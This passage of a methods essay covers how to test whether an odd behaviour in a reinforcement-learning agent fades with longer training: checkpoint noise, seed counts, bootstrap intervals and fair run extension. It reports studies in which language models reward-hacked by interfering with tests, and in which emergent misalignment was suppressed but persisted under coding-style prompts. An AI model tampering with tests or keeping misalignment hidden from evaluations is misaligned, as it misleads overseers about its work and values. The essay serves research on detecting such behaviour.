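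Those percentages are for value-based agents and may not hold for agents trained by policy gradients. But *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes the same kind of churn in policy networks, whose output changes in states outside the latest batch of experience.

A run's score can vary widely between checkpoints, even late in training. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) tested each run at 501 checkpoints. Over the last 20, the standard deviation of a typical run's return was 5 to 21 points for two deep value-based agents and at most 0.6 for the paper's proposed method.

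Averaging over perhaps five or ten checkpoints saved close together removes much of this noise. Requiring the same result at two consecutive checkpoints is a weaker safeguard. *StructRL* uses this rule for success, with 25 checkpoints per run and one test episode at each. Suppose a researcher used the same rule and test schedule to decide whether a detour had faded. If the detour still occurred in half of all episodes, and episodes were independent, the chance of wrongly concluding that it had faded would be over 99 per cent.

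Choosing a checkpoint after seeing the results is worse than choosing it beforehand. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, compared final scores on an Atari benchmark with the highest scores from several evaluations. Which of these scores was used made more difference than which algorithm was used.

### What to measure at each checkpoint

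Each checkpoint needs a measure of competence and a separate detour rate. For the key collector, competence could be the share of available chests it opens in ordinary mazes, along with its success in very simple mazes with one key and one chest, which test the component skills.

Accuracy and behaviour can vary independently. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a language model to reason in Greek and repeated the training with three seeds. Accuracy varied by 7.7 percentage points across the seeds, but the reasoning was always in Greek and its average length stayed between 132 and 152 words. Measuring only accuracy would have missed how stable the behaviour was.

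The agent should also play the test levels both by sampling actions from its own probabilities, as in training, and by always taking the most likely action. If the detour appears only with sampling, the agent prefers another route and takes the detour occasionally, as in a slow tail or at an entropy floor. If it appears both ways, the detour is the agent's first choice in those mazes.

Sampling actions can inflate the detour rate if a detour is loosely defined. An agent that acts at random in 1 per cent of its steps makes at least one random move in about 63 per cent of 100-step episodes, and counting any stray step as a detour could flag most of those episodes. Long detours are harder to explain as noise, because ten wrong steps in a row, each with an independent chance of 5 per cent, would happen about once in ten trillion attempts. But a single stray step may still start a long detour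 by bringing the agent close to a key, after which it follows its usual preference.

Always taking the most likely action also has drawbacks. A change in the detour's probability from 49 to 51 per cent can switch the measured rate from 0 to 100 per cent. An agent without memory can also walk in circles for a whole episode, because the same observation always leads to the same action. This would look like incompetence even if the agent finds its way easily when it samples its actions.

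### How counting can mislead

Suppose a researcher counts detours only in successful episodes. At an early checkpoint, an agent takes the detour in 400 of 1,000 episodes and runs out of time in 350 of those, while all the other episodes succeed. Only 50 of the 650 successful episodes contain a detour, a rate of 8 per cent. At a later checkpoint, the agent moves faster and completes all 1,000 episodes, taking the detour in 300 of them, so the rate is 30 per cent. The measured rate has almost quadrupled, although the true rate has fallen from 40 to 30 per cent. Counting detours in every episode, and reporting failures alongside, avoids this problem.

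Averages can hide a few mazes in which the agent always behaves oddly. A detour rate of 5 per cent may mean that the agent has a small chance of a detour in every maze, or that it takes the detour every time in 5 mazes out of 100. With ten plays per maze, the second case is easy to recognise, because the agent takes ten detours in each of five mazes and none in the rest. The researcher can then look at what those five mazes have in common.

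Averages over runs can also hide unusual agents. Patterson and colleagues trained many agents on simple tasks with DQN, a common value-based algorithm. In one task, Cliff World, some agents got stuck in a corner in every episode, and a few learned to jump off the cliff straight away. The interquartile mean, which Agarwal and colleagues recommend for summarising a few runs on many tasks, discards the top and bottom quarter of the scores, so it can leave out agents like these. Shah and colleagues also excluded the best and worst of their ten seeds in Monster Gridworld, so their averages would not show a single run that behaved very differently.

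Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting, for each possible score, the share of runs that exceed it. A researcher can plot detour rates the same way, so that a few stuck mazes or runs stand out at the high end.

The number of training steps is a poor substitute for a measure of an agent's competence. In *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*, Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) describe their winning entries to Mouse vs. AI, a 2025 competition in which an agent searches a 3D landscape for a target sphere. One track scored how well the agent's network predicts recordings from more than 19,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice doing the same task. Pham and colleagues compare ten "checkpoints" with between 60,000 and 1.14 million training steps. They conclude that longer training does not steadily improve the score and that about 200,000 steps is best.

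The results don't support an optimum at 200,000 steps. The model with 1.14 million steps scored highest, at 0.1517. Two models with almost exactly 200,000 steps scored 0.1507 and 0.1470, a gap of 0.0037, while the best and worst of the nine models that share an architecture differ by only 0.0050. The tenth model is a much smaller network of a different design.

The checkpoints also don't appear to come from a single run. Pham and colleagues never say they come from one run, and a run that saves its parameters every 20,000 steps would not produce two different models at 200,000. The learning rates they list for this track range from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 9 × 10⁻⁶. The uneven scores they attribute to training length could therefore come from differences in seed or learning rate.

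These scores don't measure task success either. Pham and colleagues report that most of the models scored 89 to 91 per cent on the competition's behavioural measure, but they don't break this down by checkpoint, so we don't know whether the model with 520,000 steps navigated better than the one with 80,000. A researcher studying a detour can avoid this problem by following one run at a time and plotting the detour rate against measured competence as well as against steps.

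### Extending a run fairly

Extended training sounds simple, because it seems enough to load the last checkpoint and carry on. But many training setups lower the learning rate as the run proceeds. Pham and colleagues used a linear decay to zero, which for a run of planned length T and a starting rate h₀ is

$$h(t) = h_0\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

At t = T the learning rate is zero. The learning rate multiplies everything else in the formula for the pressure against a detour, so the detour's logit stops changing, no matter how much worse the detour is than the direct route or how often the choice arises. A researcher who adds 100 million steps at a learning rate of zero and finds that the detour persists therefore learns nothing about the agent.

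When the learning rate decays linearly to zero, learning slows well before the end of the run. The total change that training can make depends on the learning rate summed over all the steps. For an initial rate h₀ and T steps, a linear decay gives a sum of h₀T/2, half that of a constant rate, and the last tenth of the run contributes only 1 per cent of it. If the detour rate levels off near the end of such a run, it may be because the agent was hardly learning any more.

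The most direct solution is to resume the run after restoring everything that affects training, including the network's parameters, the optimiser's running averages and any statistics that the agent uses to normalise its input. The *StructRL* runs stopped and resumed repeatedly because of time limits on the computers, without any change to their planned number of steps. Resuming is a fair test if the learning rate was constant. If it has decayed to zero, the researcher has to raise it again, which is itself an intervention because large updates can remove a detour or bring back an old one, regardless of what the agent experiences. A change within the first few updates after the restart probably comes from the higher learning rate, whereas a gradual decline over tens of millions of steps looks more like learning.

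Branching avoids the jump in learning rate by continuing from a checkpoint saved before the rate became small, using the rate the run had at that checkpoint. In a 200-million-step run with linear decay, the rate at 100 million steps is half the starting rate. Holding it there for another 150 million steps doubles the total learning up to that point. The researcher can continue several copies with different seeds but should change nothing else, because other changes can themselves disrupt the agent. When Pham and colleagues added a memory module to an already trained network, its reward dropped from about −20 to −50 and did not recover within 100,000 steps.

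Branches share their earlier training, so agreement among them doesn't show that fresh runs would agree. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this warning about its own results, which came from three seeds started from one partly trained model. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical runs from one checkpoint of a language model ended within 1.6 percentage points of each other on the main tests. This suggests the last stage of training was repeatable, but a different starting checkpoint might have led to different results.

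The last option is to retrain from the beginning with a longer schedule. If the new run is planned for 400 million steps, its learning rate at 200 million is still half the starting rate, while the original run's rate had reached zero by then. The two runs are therefore comparable only at their ends.

| Method | What else changes | What the result applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Resume at a constant learning rate | Nothing, if all of the training state is restored | This agent under more of the same training |
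| Resume and raise the learning rate | Larger steps, which can disturb behaviour | This agent, with the restart as a rival explanation |
| Branch from an earlier checkpoint | The learning-rate schedule from that point on | Agents that share this one's early history |
| Retrain with a longer schedule | The learning rate throughout the run, and in practice the luck of the run | What the training setup produces when it runs for longer |

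Another test compares long runs with fresh starts. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) compared runs of 1,400 steps with two restarts of 800 steps, four of 400 or eight of 200, with ten runs for each arrangement. This comparison can expose stalled training, because a fresh start may find a better policy that a stalled run would never reach.

### How many runs

A thousand test episodes from one agent still measure only one result of training, so a researcher has to repeat the training to learn what a setup tends to produce. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) therefore treats the run as the unit of replication, and its checkpoints and any continuations from them as repeated measurements of that run. *Why2Speak* (2026) adds that tests on individual examples can't establish a difference between two rewards when each was used in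 only one training run.

*HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) reports a trend that disappeared when the experiment was repeated with new seeds. The researchers fine-tuned a model on four amounts of data. With their original seed, a score on which lower is better improved steadily from 0.049 to 0.035 as the data grew, and for one of the increases in data, a confidence interval for the change, computed over the test items, excluded zero. When they repeated the experiment with three new seeds, the average scores for the four amounts were 0.0397, 0.0403, 0.0407 and 0.0407. The experiment varied the amount of data, not the length of training, but a detour rate that falls across the checkpoints of one run could similarly mislead a researcher who took it for a property of the training setup.

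Runs in which the detour never fades also belong in the analysis. Suppose it fades at 80, 120 and 150 million steps in three runs and is still there at 200 million in two others. Averaging only the first three gives 117 million steps, which underestimates the fading time for the training setup. For the other two runs, the researcher knows only that fading takes more than 200 million steps. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* treats such values as lower bounds.

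The number of runs also limits what a researcher can say about rare outcomes. Let q be the true share of runs that end up with the detour, under a threshold fixed in advance. The probability that none of n independent runs has it is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on q after seeing no cases is the value at which this probability is 5 per cent:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

If none of five seeds produces a detour, the upper bound on the share of all runs that would have one is 45 per cent. If all five produce one, the true share could be as low as 55 per cent. *Reinforcement learning for control of partial differential equations* (2026) gives 5 to 20 runs as standard practice, and even 20 runs without a detour leave an upper bound of 14 per cent.

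The same formula gives the number of runs needed to see a rare outcome at least once with 95 per cent probability:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)}$$

To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing an outcome at least once, an experiment needs 59 runs if the outcome occurs in 5 per cent of runs, and about 1,500 if it occurs in one in 500. A maze study with 512 seeds would have had only a 64 per cent chance of catching a one-in-500 outcome. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5 per cent of DQN runs failed badly in a task called PuddleWorld. A set of ten runs would miss all such failures about 60 per cent of the time.

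These figures apply to behaviour that only some runs acquire. If every run takes the detour in 5 per cent of its episodes, and the episodes are independent, 59 episodes from a single run are enough to see the detour at least once with the same probability.

Comparing two training setups, such as a standard and a longer schedule, is a different calculation. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, brought power analysis to this problem, which means working out in advance how many runs would reveal a difference of a given size. If results vary between seeds with standard deviation σ and the true difference is Δ, the usual approximation for the number of runs per setup is

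$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The constants correspond to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With σ at 5 percentage points, detecting a difference of 5 points takes 16 runs per setup, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes 99. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the same numbers and stresses that σ must be the spread between seeds, not the variation within one evaluation.

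Researchers usually need fewer runs when they extend existing ones, because they can compare each run with itself. If the detour rate falls in all n runs, the two-sided probability of such agreement by chance is 2 × 0.5ⁿ, which is 12.5 per cent for four runs. *Synthetic and Derived Training Images for Campus Waste Detection* (2026) points out that even a unanimous result from four seeds can't reach the conventional 5 per cent threshold. A unanimous result from six runs can, because the probability falls to 3.1 per cent.

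### Resampling over seeds

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, showed how much small groups of runs can differ by luck. They trained ten simulated running robots with identical settings but different seeds, then split them into two groups of five. The groups' average learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), although only their seeds were different. Ten runs can be split in half in 126 ways, and some of those splits will look extreme, so the experiment shows that such a gap can arise, but not how often.

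Henderson and colleagues used the bootstrap to express this kind of uncertainty, and later guidance also recommends it. The researcher draws n runs at random, with replacement, from the original n, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. She computes the average detour rate for that sample, then repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times. The confidence interval is the range containing the middle 95 per cent of these averages.

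The analyst must resample whole training runs rather than individual episodes. Suppose five agents, each trained with a different seed, play 1,000 test episodes each. Four never take the detour and one takes it half the time, so the average rate is 10 per cent. Resampling all 5,000 episodes as if they were independent gives an interval of about 9 to 11 per cent, while resampling runs gives about 0 to 30 per cent. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) shows that pooling episodes shrinks the seeds' contribution to the variance by a factor equal to the number of episodes per seed, which is 1,000 here.

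To include uncertainty from testing as well, a researcher can draw runs and then draw test items within each run, as in *How Much, Then Where* (2026). That paper used only three seeds and calls its intervals approximate.

Resampling fails when a rare outcome never appears in the sample. If all five agents have a detour rate of zero, every resampled average is also zero, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. The formula for q_max is appropriate in that case, and gives an upper bound of 45 per cent. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* uses the bootstrap for average returns but, for this or a similar reason, uses a different interval for the probability that a new run succeeds. When none of 50 seeds succeeds, that interval is 0 to 7.1 per cent.

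The minimum number of runs needed depends on the task. Agarwal and colleagues checked bootstrap intervals against a pool of 200 runs and found them reliable with about ten or more runs but too narrow with three. But each run covered 26 games, and they resampled within every game, so a study of one detour in one task has much less data from the same number of runs. In PuddleWorld, where a few runs fail badly, Patterson and colleagues needed about 20 runs for accurate intervals and 30 for an accurate average. They consider five runs too few for strong claims in almost all cases.

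*CRAX* (2026), which introduces a set of safety tasks for reinforcement learning, reports how intervals narrow with more seeds. Averaged over its tasks, the 95 per cent interval extended about 90 per cent of the mean to either side with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. A task can also look settled after a few seeds when it isn't, and the interval alone is not enough to tell.

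A confidence interval for the average is also a poor guide to how much individual agents differ. For that, Patterson and colleagues recommend a tolerance interval, a range that contains a chosen share of all the agents the training would produce, with a stated confidence. Without assumptions about the shape of the distribution, the range from the lowest to the highest detour rate needs 46 runs to cover 90 per cent of agents with 95 per cent confidence.

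When an interval is too wide, more runs are not always the remedy. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) separates the variation due to seeds, test maps and repeated evaluation. If m runs all play the same K mazes N times each, and one ignores interactions between runs and mazes, the variance of the average detour rate is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{m} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{maze}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{play}}}{mKN}$$

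Adding more runs does not reduce the middle term, because every run uses the same mazes. In the example with one odd agent out of five, the first term is 0.01 and the last is at most 0.00005, so extra test episodes would hardly narrow the interval. To narrow it, the researcher would have to train more agents.

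## What does it show if the behaviour fades?

Suppose a researcher tests the key collector at successive checkpoints and finds that its detour rate in key-rich mazes falls from 40 to 5 per cent, while the share of chests it opens rises. We would expect this pattern if the detours came from undertraining, because the learning that makes an agent better at its task should also remove behaviour that reduces its reward. An agent with a stable objective of collecting keys should instead collect surplus keys more efficiently as its skills improve.

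The rise in competence matters because a detour can also disappear when an agent gets worse. *CARE-PO* (2026) gives an example from language models that call tools, meaning other programs such as search engines, during a task. It introduces a method for controlling how many calls a model makes and compares it with a rival method, OTC-PO. After 1,000 training steps with OTC-PO, a 27-billion-parameter model had stopped calling tools altogether, and its success rate in training had fallen too. A researcher who counted every tool call as a detour would have seen the behaviour fade completely, although the model had lost a useful skill. A model of the same size trained with CARE-PO levelled off at about three calls per attempt, and its success rate did not decline.

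### What strengthens the inference

If the detour fades with longer training in several seeds, luck is a less likely explanation. If training doesn't penalise it and its frequency only drifts, the detour should fade in some runs and grow in others.

The behaviour should also fade on levels the agent has never seen. An agent that practises on a fixed set of levels can learn the right route through each one, so its detour could fade there but persist in a new maze. If the detour fades on unseen levels too, that suggests the agent has learned something more general.

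The detour rate can also fall because the agent has fewer chances to take the detour. Suppose that at an early checkpoint, the agent passes close to a surplus key in 800 of 1,000 episodes while already holding enough keys, and fetches it in 400. At a later checkpoint it takes straighter routes, so it passes such a key in only 200 of 1,000 episodes and fetches it in 100. The detour rate has fallen from 40 to 10 per cent, but the agent still fetches the surplus key half the time when it passes one. To rule out this explanation, the researcher can start test episodes from fixed positions in which the agent holds enough keys and a surplus one lies nearby.

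Fading is stronger evidence of undertraining when the agent faces the same choice in training and the detour fades at roughly the rate expected from how often the choice arises and how much reward the detour loses. The key collector's training mazes contain no surplus keys, so training can't correct its detour directly. If the detour fades in key-rich mazes, the change would have to come from something the agent learned in ordinary mazes, or from drift.

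### Inefficiencies that faded during training

Several papers on language models with tools have tracked an apparent inefficiency through training and found that it fell. The model in *OpenThinkIMG* (2025) answers questions about images and can call visual tools. It made about 0.63 calls per example early in reinforcement learning, and the figure had settled between 0.10 and 0.12 by steps 250 to 300. *OpenThinkIMG* attributes the drop to the model learning to leave out redundant calls, but the count also includes useful calls.

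*AdaTooler-V* (2025) reports a similar fall as the model became more competent. During reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from about 0.60 to 0.70, while the average response quickly became shorter and then levelled off. The model had previously learned from examples to call tools, although many of the images were simple enough to answer without them. The paper attributes the shorter responses to the loss of these unnecessary calls, though response length measures that only indirectly.

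To show that a tool call is wasteful, we need to know how the model would have done without it. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) makes this comparison for a tool that crops and enlarges part of an image. A call can help with a question the model would otherwise get wrong, or spoil one it would have got right. Training reduced the harm from calls more reliably than it produced lasting gains. This also held when the reward included a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used the tool. A harmful call is close to a detour in the sense used here, because it measurably worsens the model's performance.

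The same paper also shows why a fade needs careful interpretation. In one comparison, the researchers removed the tool during training. For one of their models, Qwen2.5-VL, both the gains and the harm from tool calls had fallen close to zero by the final checkpoint. Training can't have penalised harmful calls, because the model had no tool to call, so the harm must have faded for another reason.

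A behaviour can also become rarer but remain pronounced when it does occur. *PRIOR* (2026) started the same reinforcement learning from three models that had learned to make few, a moderate number or many tool calls. All three reached about the same training accuracy. The model that started with many calls soon used tools much less often, and near the end it used them in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts. In those attempts, it still averaged between 2.3 and 3.5 calls, compared with about four at the start. The model that started with a moderate number used tools in about 20 per cent of attempts by the end, and its average in those attempts fell from 2.4 calls to 1.6. For the key collector, a researcher should record both how often the agent takes a detour and how many surplus keys it collects on each one.

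Shorter episodes are even weaker evidence, because an agent can use fewer turns without dropping any wasteful actions. In *CUA-Gym* (2026), agents that operate a computer learned to complete tasks in 33 to 45 per cent fewer turns with the same performance, partly by raising the average number of actions per turn from about one to between 1.4 and 1.9. If the number of turns falls by 40 per cent and the number of actions per turn rises from 1 to 1.67, the total number of actions stays the same.

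Looping is easier to define. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) counts an action as repetitive if the action or the observation that follows it has already occurred in the same episode. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, an agent trained with the paper's method averaged about 22 steps per episode, compared with about 32 for an agent trained with another method. Both agents nearly always chose valid actions, and the first agent's main advantage was that it rarely repeated an action that had already failed. This compares two training methods, so it doesn't show that looping faded during either run.

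### Cheating that stopped and then returned

Even a well-measured fade has three possible explanations. The agent may have lost the tendency behind the behaviour. It may have kept the tendency but stopped acting on it because the behaviour went unrewarded for a time. Or it may still behave this way in situations that the test does not include.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) describe a behaviour that faded in a way that fits the explanation about reward. They trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, to solve programming problems. A program earned a reward of 0.5 if it compiled and another 3 if it passed every test. They also left a loophole that let the models interfere with the tests, but never prompted them to use it.

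In roughly the first 10 training steps, both models often tried to cheat, but most attempts failed and earned little reward. From about step 10 to step 25, they mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, though they rarely succeeded on the medium and hard ones. After about step 25, they found a different way to cheat that worked, and cheating came to dominate the rest of the 200-step run. Both models followed this sequence in all five seeds.

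A researcher who stopped at step 20 would have seen cheating fade in every run. The agreement between seeds would have shown that this training setup regularly produces the fade, but not that the fade would last. Someone testing at doubling intervals would have seen the honest period only once, at step 16.

Competence would have been a better warning sign, because the models turned away from cheating without becoming good at the task. The fade therefore lacked the clear rise in competence that would support undertraining as the explanation. By the end, Phi cheated on 99.9 per cent of test problems when it had the opportunity and solved only 1.2 per cent when it had no opportunity to cheat. The same model trained without the loophole solved 15.2 per cent. Llama's cheating rate was 78.9 per cent, and it solved 1.9 per cent of the problems honestly, compared with 6.8 per cent after training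 without the loophole.

Wu and Tang suspected that cheating returned because honest work earned too little reward. In one of two experiments testing this, they replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi then kept solving problems honestly and did not return to cheating during the run, but Llama, which solved fewer of the easier problems, did.

The other experiment limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each training update. Each step produced 256 answers, and the limit ranged from 50 down to 10. With lower limits, both models went back to cheating after a shorter honest period.

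The training algorithm helps to explain why scarcity matters. It generates 16 answers to each problem and scores each one relative to the others:

$$A = \frac{r - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here r is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If every answer compiles and a share q of the group earns the full reward, each fully rewarded answer has an advantage of

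$$A = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

Suppose one answer cheats successfully and the 15 honest ones all fail. The pass rate q is then 1/16, and the cheating answer's advantage is about 3.9. If eight of the honest answers also pass, q is 9/16 and the advantage falls to about 0.9. The successful cheat gets more than four times as much reinforcement in the first case as in the second. Wu and Tang do not present this calculation, but it is consistent with both of their experiments.

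The behaviour also returned in a new form. Wu and Tang suggest that practice at solving problems honestly may have helped the models find a way of cheating that worked, although they did not test this. A detector that recognised only the original, failed method would have missed the behaviour's return.

These models were reward hacking, so they could rediscover behaviour that earned reward. A detour that can only reduce reward should not return for this reason. The risk of a return applies to odd behaviour that might increase reward if the agent became better at it, or if the intended task became harder.

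### Suppressed misalignment under longer training

Researchers can also make a behaviour fade by intervening in training. Two interventions targeting emergent misalignment had different results when training continued. In emergent misalignment, a language model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong financial advice, also starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, first looked for internal features that control this behaviour. A feature here is a pattern in the network's internal activity. They picked 20 features in one layer that could produce misaligned answers when strengthened and reduce them when weakened. They then fine-tuned the original model on bad financial advice with an added penalty:

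$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda L_{\text{block}}$$

Training minimizes this total loss. The task loss measures how poorly the model reproduces the training examples. The blocking loss is zero unless a chosen feature moves beyond its original level in the harmful direction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

After one epoch (one pass through the training data), the ordinary fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 40 per cent of the test prompts. A strong penalty cut this to 2.8 per cent, but 12 per cent of answers were then incoherent. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept the penalty and trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even when the penalty was strong.

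Their follow-up experiments suggest that the model had learned another internal way to produce the same behaviour. Misalignment still returned when they froze all the layers after the blocked one, so those layers did not need to change. It disappeared when they replaced the blocked layer's activity with the original model's while each answer was being generated. They then searched that layer again and found other features that could control the behaviour. Penalising these features along with the original set kept misalignment lower throughout longer training.

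Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used a stricter intervention. He compared a model's internal activity when a prompt described the writer as reckless with its activity when the prompt described the writer as careful, keeping the text of the answer identical. This gave him a small set of directions, up to four in each of three layers. Throughout fine-tuning, he removed them from the layer's activity h:

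$$h \leftarrow h - QQ^{\top}h$$

The columns of Q are the chosen directions, so the operation sets the activity along each one to zero. After one epoch, misalignment was 0.0 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent without the intervention and 27.5 per cent when Nadaf removed random directions instead. After two epochs it was 0.024 per cent, compared with 25.3 per cent without the intervention. Given how he averages the 700 answers, 0.024 per cent corresponds to about one misaligned answer.

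| | Ustaomeroglu and Qu | Nadaf |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
| Intervention | Penalty on 20 features in one layer | Complete removal of up to four directions in each of three layers |
| Bad advice in the trained subject | Mostly kept | Lost |
| Result of longer training | Misalignment gradually returned over further epochs | Misalignment stayed near zero through a second epoch |

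The penalty left other internal routes open, including routes through the same layer, while the training data kept reinforcing bad advice. Complete removal may have closed more of those routes. But the two studies also differ in the model and in how they chose what to suppress, so the comparison can't show that complete removal made the second result last. Nadaf also tested only one extra epoch. He describes the BLOCK-EM penalty as failing by a second epoch, while Ustaomeroglu and Qu themselves report a gradual return.

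The loss of the narrow behaviour complicates Nadaf's result further. The model gave bad advice in 90 per cent of the scored answers on its training subject without the intervention, and in none with it. Nadaf points out that this measure uses the same alignment score as the main result, so the drop is not independent evidence. He also can't tell whether the intervention removed a tendency towards misalignment or the ability to represent a bad character at all.

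Another possible explanation is that restoring these directions hid something the model had learned. The model learned without them, but Nadaf switched the intervention off before testing, which restored them. Testing the model with the directions still removed would help to settle the point, but none of the experiments he lists does this.

In both studies, an intervention suppressed the behaviour, so neither shows an undertrained agent learning to drop it. They are still relevant when a behaviour fades without an intervention, because a low rate can depend on a constraint in training, and the trained network may still be able to produce the behaviour in another way.

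### When the test no longer triggers the behaviour

A behaviour that fades on a test can also persist outside it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it broadly misaligned, and then on ordinary helpful conversations. They used 100, 1,000 or 10,000 conversations, with three seeds for each amount. More conversations led to fewer misaligned answers on the standard test questions, and after 10,000 the rate was close to zero.

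The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as Python code, which resembled the original training data. The rate of misaligned answers was about ten times as high, but still only 0.41 per cent, or about 10 of 2,400 answers (eight questions, with 100 answers to each from each of three seeds). The further training had therefore removed most of the behaviour under both kinds of prompt, and what remained appeared more often when the prompt resembled the original training data.

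The contrast was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data in a single training run. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time on the standard questions and 22.3 per cent of the time with the coding instruction. This experiment compares mixtures, not checkpoints, but it shows how much misalignment the standard questions can miss.

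Nadaf tested more directly whether a tendency had been removed or only hidden. He edited a model's weights to remove the directions associated with misalignment, then added those directions back to its internal activity in increasing doses. If the edit had removed the tendency, the model should have needed a larger dose than the unedited model before it began to favour misaligned answers, but it needed the same dose.

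If the key collector's odd behaviour fades in one set of key-rich mazes, the researcher should therefore test the agent in mazes more like those in which it first learned to fetch keys. The researcher can keep the wall patterns and starting positions typical of training and change only the numbers of keys and chests. These tests need enough episodes to detect the behaviour if it still occurs occasionally. If it occurs in 0.41 per cent of episodes, the researcher needs about 730 independent episodes for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

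## Can a lasting detour serve the intended task?

A detour can persist in an agent that has become good at its task because the detour helps, so its persistence alone doesn't show that the agent has learned a different objective. Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a skilled agent that sometimes walks in circles without touching a box. Most of the circling seems to give the agent's network time to work out a plan, even though it looks like poor training or an odd preference.

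### The puzzle and the network

A Sokoban level is a grid of walls and floor with equal numbers of boxes and target squares, and the player has to get every box onto a target. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The levels in this study were 10 by 10 squares, including the outer wall, with four boxes each. The agent could move up, down, left or right. Its reward was +1 for pushing a box onto a target, -1 for pushing one off, +10 for finishing the level and -0.1 for every step.

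With that penalty and a discount factor of 0.97, a four-step circle at the start of a level that would otherwise take 30 steps lowers the discounted return by at least 0.6. This is over 15 times the reduction from the four-step delay in the earlier example, where γ = 0.999. Training should therefore push strongly against circling that does nothing useful.

The agent's network is recurrent, meaning it carries internal activity, called its hidden state, from one time step to the next. It runs through its three layers three times per step, so each step continues the earlier computation for nine more layers, even if the agent's move achieves nothing on the board.

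The agent trained for about 2 billion steps on 900,000 levels. By the end it was clearly competent at Sokoban, solving 99.3 per cent of new levels of the kind it had trained on, 76.6 per cent of a medium-difficulty set and 42.8 per cent of a hard set.

In one medium level, this agent walked down, up, down, up and down before it pushed its first box, then solved the level. When the researchers gave it extra time before its first move, it went straight to the first box and played the same solution.

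### Evidence that circling buys computation

To study pacing in many levels, the researchers needed a definition that a program could apply. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a summary of the work from the research organisation FAR AI, defines pacing as anything that creates a cycle in the sequence of game states, which means the agent and all the boxes return to an earlier arrangement. In 50,000 medium levels, most cycles started within the first five steps, when the agent had spent the least time on the puzzle.

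The researchers also examined the agent's plan during these cycles. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the hidden state to predict which squares the agent will push a box from and in which direction. They scored the predictions with F1, which is high only if the probe finds most of the pushes and makes few false predictions. When they edited the hidden state to change the predicted push, the agent often pushed the box in the new direction, so the probe was detecting something that affects the agent's moves.

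When a cycle began, the plan's F1 score was 51 per cent, compared with 68 per cent otherwise. The plan also improved at least 1.6 times as fast during cycles. Garriga-Alonso and colleagues give two sets of figures, 0.96 against 0.60 percentage points per step and 1.40 against 0.84. The comparison steps came from similar points in other episodes, so rapid improvement at the start of an episode doesn't fully explain the difference. But plans were worse when cycles began and so had more room to improve, which could explain some of it.

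Stronger evidence comes from letting the agent compute before it moves. The researchers showed the network the opening position several times before its first action, updating its hidden state each time. They call these repetitions thinking steps, and six of them removed about 75 per cent of the cycles that would have started in the first five steps. An agent that preferred walking in circles should still have done so after the wait.

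They then did the same in the middle of levels, replacing a cycle of n moves with n thinking steps. In at least 60 per cent of levels, the agent's behaviour was identical for at least 30 steps after the point where the cycle would have ended. In 82 per cent of cases, no new cycle started in the n steps after the wait. Waiting could therefore usually replace the walking.

Extra computation also improved results. Six thinking steps raised the share of medium levels the agent solved from 76.6 to 81.3 per cent, and more steps brought no further gain. The agent solved 6.9 per cent of the levels only with the extra steps, and 2.2 per cent only without them. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, also found that a separate agent of the same type solved more medium and hard levels when it had to stand still first. That result supports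 the benefit of thinking time but does not measure circling.

### When a circle is worth its cost

Suppose that an agent solves a level in 30 steps with probability p, and that a four-step circle first would raise that probability to p′. Ignore the rewards for individual boxes, and let a failed episode last 105 steps, about the average limit in training. The discounted returns are about 2.14 for a solution in 30 steps, 1.51 for one in 34 and −3.20 for a failure. The circle pays if

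$$\frac{p'}{p} > \frac{2.14 + 3.20}{1.51 + 3.20} \approx 1.13$$

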